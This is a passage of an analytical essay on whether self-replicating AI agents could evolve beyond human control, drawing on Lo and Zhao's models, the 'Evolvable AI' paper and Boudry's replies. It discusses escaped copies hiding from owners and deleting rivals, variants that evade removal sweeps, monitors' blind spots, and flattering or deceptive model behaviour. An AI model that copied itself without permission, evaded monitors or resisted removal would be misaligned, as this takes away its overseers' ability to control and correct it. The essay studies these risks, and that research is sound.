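In their model, people either maintain that ability or rely on AI. Those who maintain it have a fraction h fewer offspring in normal times, because relying on AI is more productive. In each human generation there is a probability q that AI fails, and then only the independent people reproduce. If f is the share of people who stay independent, the population's long-run growth rate is:

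q log[f(1 − h)] + (1 − q) log(1 − hf)

The first part is what happens when AI fails and the second is what happens when it works. Growth is highest where the gain from slightly more independence in bad times equals the loss in good times, or q/f = (1 − q)h/(1 − hf). Solving for f gives:

f = q/h, with a maximum of 1

The less often AI fails, the fewer people stay independent. Lo and Zhao then assume that the replication penalty people can impose on self-directed AI is proportional to this share. In their example, independence costs 30 per cent (h = 0.3), the highest possible penalty is 0.5, and good behaviour costs an AI system 20 per cent of its resources. Even with perfect judges, the penalty must then be above 0.2 for well-behaved systems to spread faster. Their formulas give:

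| Chance that AI fails in a human generation | People who stay independent | Penalty they can impose | Systems that spread faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0.50 | Well-behaved |
| 15% | 50% | 0.25 | Well-behaved |
| 12% | 40% | 0.20 | Neither |
| 6% | 20% | 0.10 | Self-directed |
| 3% | 10% | 0.05 | Self-directed |

In this model, making AI more reliable can therefore lead people to lose control over it, even though nobody decides to give up that control. The number of AI generations in one human generation also matters, because each brings another chance of failure. If AI fails in 1 per cent of its generations, people keep enough independence when at least 13 AI generations fit into a human generation. If it fails in 0.2 per cent, at least 64 must fit. With human generations of 25 years, each AI generation would then have to last less than five months.

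The model's account of people is very rough. In the model, everyone who relies on AI has no children if it fails. Its mechanism is human reproduction over decades, whereas a company can lose its expertise in a few years when experienced staff leave. The trade-off is more convincing than the mechanism, because a firm whose agents almost never fail has little reason to pay engineers who could run its systems without them.

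Lo and Zhao's assumption that control depends on people's average independence from AI is also doubtful. A small team of specialists could keep the ability to shut down a data centre even if everyone else relied on AI completely. Governments and companies can pay for skills that individuals would let lapse, and regulators could require regular drills in which staff run essential services without AI. Lo and Zhao agree that stronger control may need institutions of this kind, since individual incentives would not support it.

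### Can automatic limits replace human reviewers?

Spending caps, logs and automatic limits may control copying better than people, who get tired when they click "approve" hundreds of times a day. A limit applies to every request at any hour and can act much faster than a person. Suppose an agent rents one chip at $3 an hour and doubles the number every hour. In the twelfth hour it would hold 2,048 chips, and its total bill would reach about $12,300 by the end of that hour. A quota of 50 chips would stop the growth in the seventh hour, when the agent tried to go from 32 to 64.

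A quota takes effect before the chips start, whereas some cloud budgets only send a warning once spending passes the chosen amount, unless the customer has set up an automatic stop. Billing data can also arrive hours late, so an owner who relied on a warning might not learn about the 2,048 chips until the next morning.

Caps control how many copies run, however, and do much less to control which kinds. In the report's first example, a company's demand for two chatbots grew until 83 per cent of the copies were of A, which spent customers' money without asking. If the company had capped the total at 2,000 and divided the places by demand, it would have had about 1,660 copies of A and 340 of B. The cap would have prevented more than 7,000 copies of A but left its share at 83 per cent.

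Logs can help people choose between systems if someone analyses them. At Anthropic's scale, that means using AI to read most of the records and choose what people see. If the monitoring AI overlooks one kind of harmful action, it will overlook that action in all 30,000 agents, whereas a large group of human reviewers would at least make different mistakes from one another. Systems that happened to misbehave in the overlooked way would keep their copies, as Lo and Zhao's display type does.

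People can look for such flaws by checking a random sample of the actions that a monitor allowed. If one in 10,000 of those actions were harmful, a sample of 30,000 would contain at least one harmful action about 95 per cent of the time. One person spending ten seconds on each action could check the sample in about two working weeks, though fatigue would be a reason to share the work. The reviewers would have to recognise harmful actions without relying on the monitor's verdict, a skill that a company has less reason to keep as its monitor improves.

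## How would selection change if copying no longer needed permission?

Quotas, monitors and refusals don't affect a copy that runs where nobody applies them. Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich agree that systems reproducing outside these controls could become dangerously selfish. But the ability to copy itself freely isn't enough to make a system start evolving.

### What selection needs besides escape

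Suppose a model spreads across millions of hijacked household devices. If all the copies have the same weights and instructions, some will still last longer than others, for example because they landed on devices that nobody unplugs. The copies they make don't inherit that advantage, so the population can grow without evolving.

Selection needs inherited differences that affect how many copies a system makes of itself. Suppose one copy rewrites its instructions in a way that gives it 10 per cent more offspring per generation than the rest. Unless bad luck wipes out its first few descendants, its line will make up half the population after about 124 generations. That would take about nine months at 51 hours per generation, the longest set-up time Anthropic reported for its small model, or five days at one hour per generation.

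A drive to dominate would probably take a long series of such changes. In the May 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that such a drive must either come from programmers or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. A thousand generations would take about six weeks at an hour each, but almost six years at 51 hours each.

Selection favors different traits depending on whether machines are scarce. Faster copiers gain ground even when there are plenty of machines, as faster-dividing bacteria do when they have more broth than they can use. Once machines run short, a copy can spread only by taking a machine from another copy or from a person, so deleting rivals and hiding from owners become much more useful.

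Escaped systems would also start with the traits people had trained into them, as feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave their ancestors. That might make the first generations fairly harmless. However, a criminal could cheaply remove an open model's refusals before releasing it.

### The warning about evolvable AI

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher think these conditions may soon be in place. Their 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They expect it to emerge from current work on generative models, agents and robots, and they warn of a "major transition" in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution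 of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone choosing the criteria. The distinction closely matches the one Boudry and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral AI.

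The paper argues that some methods are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario, though it does not claim that AI has reached it. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The new version may also be better at writing further versions. The paper also notes that open models and agent templates are already easy to copy and modify, and that many users and competitors decide which of these spread. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutions behind the paper, says that, with agents, systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution may soon be possible.

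Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. People bred animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which did not make them harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals.

The paper also warns that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AI would select for systems that evade removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If each sweep removes 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only 80 per cent of an evasive variant, the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies doubles with every sweep and rises about a thousandfold after ten. If a better sweep removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but still only 80 per cent of evasive ones, the ratio rises twentyfold each time. A thorough sweep is still worthwhile if no evasive variant exists yet, because it leaves fewer copies in which one could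 arise.

The paper proposes a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as part of a wider approach of controlling replication and heredity and changing what selection rewards. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but object that regulators need a way to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. They suggest adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI. A regulator could, for instance, count how many generations of an agent had appeared without a person choosing between them.

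### Boudry's reply

Boudry argues that current systems are further from blind evolution than the paper implies. He classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people choose the coding tests that determine which agents it keeps. He makes the same argument about open models. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and nobody would call that blind selection. Many breeders with different aims should also make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

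This is a good reply to the claim that open models already evolve blindly. But independent breeders who want the same thing can still push models in the same direction, and the study of family trees on Hugging Face found that developers tend to change models in similar ways. Boudry accepts that companies may breed AI to be addictive, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes, and that this could cause social harm. He argues that human intentions would explain the harm, though not necessarily those of the model's designers.

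Boudry cites chess computers to show that cognitive ability need not reduce control, since they now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. The example is of limited use for agents, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board. An agent that carries out long tasks must find ways around obstacles, some of which are rules that people set. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

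Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a sudden worldwide outbreak. Boudry replies that natural selection had already made the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus good at spreading between hosts, whereas AI has always been under human control. An escaped AI would lack that long history of selection, though engineers could give it some of the same abilities directly.

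In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July that their comparison was about prevention. They argued that regulation could have restricted the known routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and that governments should likewise act on AI before the danger is certain. They added that people can test complex systems only by observing how the systems behave, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

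The reply also cites recent replication tests as evidence that uncontrolled evolution is possible. It describes one of these, the Palisade study, as unauthorised self-copying, although the researchers had told the models to copy themselves.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, citing deaths from fossil-fuel pollution where governments rejected nuclear power. He also argues that deceptive answers from a deployed language model do not serve the model's own interests, because its future copies do not depend on whether those answers fool anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his argument in an earlier essay that deception reduces a model's success because developers train later versions to avoid it. Developers' decisions do link a model's behaviour to its descendants, and those decisions can also reward a bad trait, as when user approval contributed to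 the release of a flattering version of GPT-4o.

The two sides are close on policy. Boudry supports the ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he thinks it is plausible that some will eventually get out anyway, through an accident or a malicious release.

### Did computer viruses ever evolve by themselves?

Boudry considers computer viruses and worms the closest existing parallel to feral AI. They have copied themselves onto other people's machines since the 1980s. A new one may spread quickly at first, but defenders then learn to recognise it, and none has led to a truly catastrophic outcome.

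However, people have made nearly all the improvements in viruses. Small changes also happen by accident. In the 1990s, Microsoft Word sometimes corrupted viruses written in its macro language while copying them, and some of the damaged versions could still spread. But there appears to be no documented case of a virus that acquired a complex new ability through a series of such accidents.

Computer viruses are poorly suited to blind evolution. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so accidental changes are rare, and those that occur usually break the program or do nothing useful. Some viruses change their own code to avoid antivirus software, but they typically generate a new disguise with each copy, so copies don't inherit one that worked. Their method of spreading also stays the same.

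Software can evolve in a more suitable environment. In Tierra, a program by the biologist Tom Ray, small programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray introduced random errors and designed a programming language that tolerated them. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. Boudry counts deception and arms races among the results of this kind of digital evolution.

The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders can contain self-copying programs that people write, but much weaker evidence about programs that could improve without an author. It also shows that software can copy itself for decades without evolving much, which supports Boudry's doubts about how quickly an escaped AI would become dangerous.

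### Agents that can rewrite their methods

The most important way an agent can differ from a virus here is by producing useful changes that its copies inherit. It can find out why an attempt failed, revise its instructions and test the new version. Its instructions are often written in ordinary language, and changing a sentence seldom stops the whole program from working.

Suppose one in a million random changes helps a virus spread, while one in 20 deliberate revisions helps an agent. If each population produces 1,000 changed copies per generation, the virus will gain a helpful change about once in 1,000 generations, while the agents will gain about 50 in every generation. These rates are invented, but even a much smaller difference would let agents adapt far faster than viruses do.

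Anthropic's experiment with notes is a small real example, because later generations inherited something that made further copying easier. But the experiment did not make different versions compete, so the improvement came from learning, not selection.

Once variants competed, selection would act on the agents' own revisions. For example, an agent told to earn money might revise its methods to earn more. Versions that also made extra copies would become common, and any version that decided to stop copying would leave no descendants. Agents that plan their revisions can therefore evolve faster, but traits that increase copying would still have an advantage. Defenders could also plan, and Boudry expects them to use well-behaved AI to hunt escaped systems.

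### Would dependence on people keep AI helpful?

Samuel Butler thought machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a model in which AI lineages sometimes suffer a shared failure, such as a fault in their weights or a power shortage. People then restore some of the systems, and a lineage may also be able to restore some of its own.

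Helping people reduces a system's reproduction in normal times, but can improve its chances of recovering from a failure if people give priority to restoring helpful systems. Dependence on people for recovery isn't enough to favor helpfulness, because if people restore helpful and self-directed systems equally often, both get the same protection but only the helpful ones reproduce less in normal times. A healthier or richer human population doesn't favor helpful systems either, since every lineage shares in the benefit.

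Lo and Zhao call the quality of human judgement targeting accuracy, s. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If people offer help only after failures, the minimum accuracy at which selection favours any helpful behaviour is:

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + a) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, c is the fraction of resources that helping uses up, and a is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and a = 0, the minimum is 0.118/0.138, or about 85.5 per cent. It rises to 92.6 per cent when a = 0.1. When a is above about 0.2, helpful behaviour brings a lineage no net advantage, even with perfect judgement.

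Meeting the minimum favours only a small amount of help. The model's most successful lineage devotes the following share of its instances to helping people:

| Targeting accuracy | No ability to self-restore | A tenth of people's ability | A fifth of people's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the best case, a lineage may do people more harm than good. In the model, helpful instances increase human population growth and self-directed ones reduce it. If the two effects are equally strong, a lineage with 20 per cent helpful instances reduces that growth overall.

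Rewards given in normal times can achieve much more than help given after failures. If rewards are given with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth at least 12.5 per cent of a system's normal output makes up for the 10 per cent it loses by being helpful. Selection then favours a fully helpful lineage. Developers and customers could provide the reward as extra computing time or money.

These incentives can weaken as AI becomes more successful. A lineage may invest in restoring itself, and a growing AI population can stretch limited human help too thinly. People may also stop judging carefully, because careful judges carry the burden of evaluation while everyone shares the benefits. AI that can't restore itself also becomes more vulnerable to failures as the human population shrinks, which under Lo and Zhao's assumptions prevents it from driving human numbers to zero. That protection disappears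 if AI can restore itself.

### How quickly could good behaviour disappear?

Lo and Zhao conclude that if people used penalties to make helpful systems common and then lifted the restrictions, helpful behaviour would erode unless people kept rewarding it in some other way. If helping uses 5 per cent of a system's resources and brings no advantage, a helpful type leaves 95 offspring for every 100 left by a self-directed type. After 50 AI generations, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value. If the two types began in equal numbers, the helpful type would then make up about 7 per cent of the total.

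Fifty AI generations take 25 years if each lasts six months. If one type made 10 per cent fewer copies than the other in each generation, its number relative to the other would fall to about 0.005 over the same period. Both calculations assume that nobody retrains the systems in the meantime and that neither type has an advantage after shared failures.

Selection can be far slower when people still favour helpful systems after failures. In the table's best case, the most successful lineage has 20 per cent helpful instances. A rival with 10 per cent grows about 1 per cent faster in each normal generation, so it is 64 per cent ahead after 49 of them. A shared failure then halves the rival's relative numbers, because people restore only helpful instances. Over all 50 generations, the rival shrinks by about 18 per cent relative to the better lineage. At that average rate, the better lineage needs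 about 590 AI generations to gain a tenfold lead, or almost 300 years at six months each. Against a rival with 30 per cent helpful instances, it needs almost 1,200 generations.

The difference arises because, once control ends, rivals that spend no resources on helping gain an advantage in every generation, whereas the insurance is useful only after rare failures. A harmful trait could therefore spread within decades even if evolution towards the best balance of traits took centuries. People would have time to intervene even in the faster case, provided they were still able to.

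### Survival is different from dominance

A small population of escaped systems could survive even if every lineage in it was dying out, as long as people kept releasing new copies. Suppose the population shrinks to 85 per cent of its size in each cycle, as in the earlier example of household devices with 71 hours per attempt. If people release ten new copies per cycle, the population settles at about 67. Because anyone can release an open model again, defenders might never eliminate such a population. The antibiotic argument of Müller and colleagues and the history of computer viruses both support this possibility.

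Neither argument shows that escaped systems could compete with supervised ones for most of the world's computing power. Matching one 100-megawatt data centre would take about 3.5 billion household devices like those in Anthropic's scenario. Escaped systems that rented or hijacked large servers could have more computing power per copy, but cloud companies would have more reason to notice them.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This makes it more likely that self-copying AI would survive without becoming dominant, but it is less reassuring about the harm a small population could do. A program on a television box benefits if the box keeps working and its owner notices nothing. It doesn't benefit in the same way from avoiding harm to people elsewhere. The Mirai botnet, for example, used devices that otherwise worked normally to attack other targets.

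Lo and Zhao's result on the end of control is the strongest support for dominance. It applies when people stop restraining the AI population as a whole. Self-directed systems could then spread through data centres they already occupy, using chips that customers still pay for. The result does not cover a few escaped copies that defenders are trying to remove.
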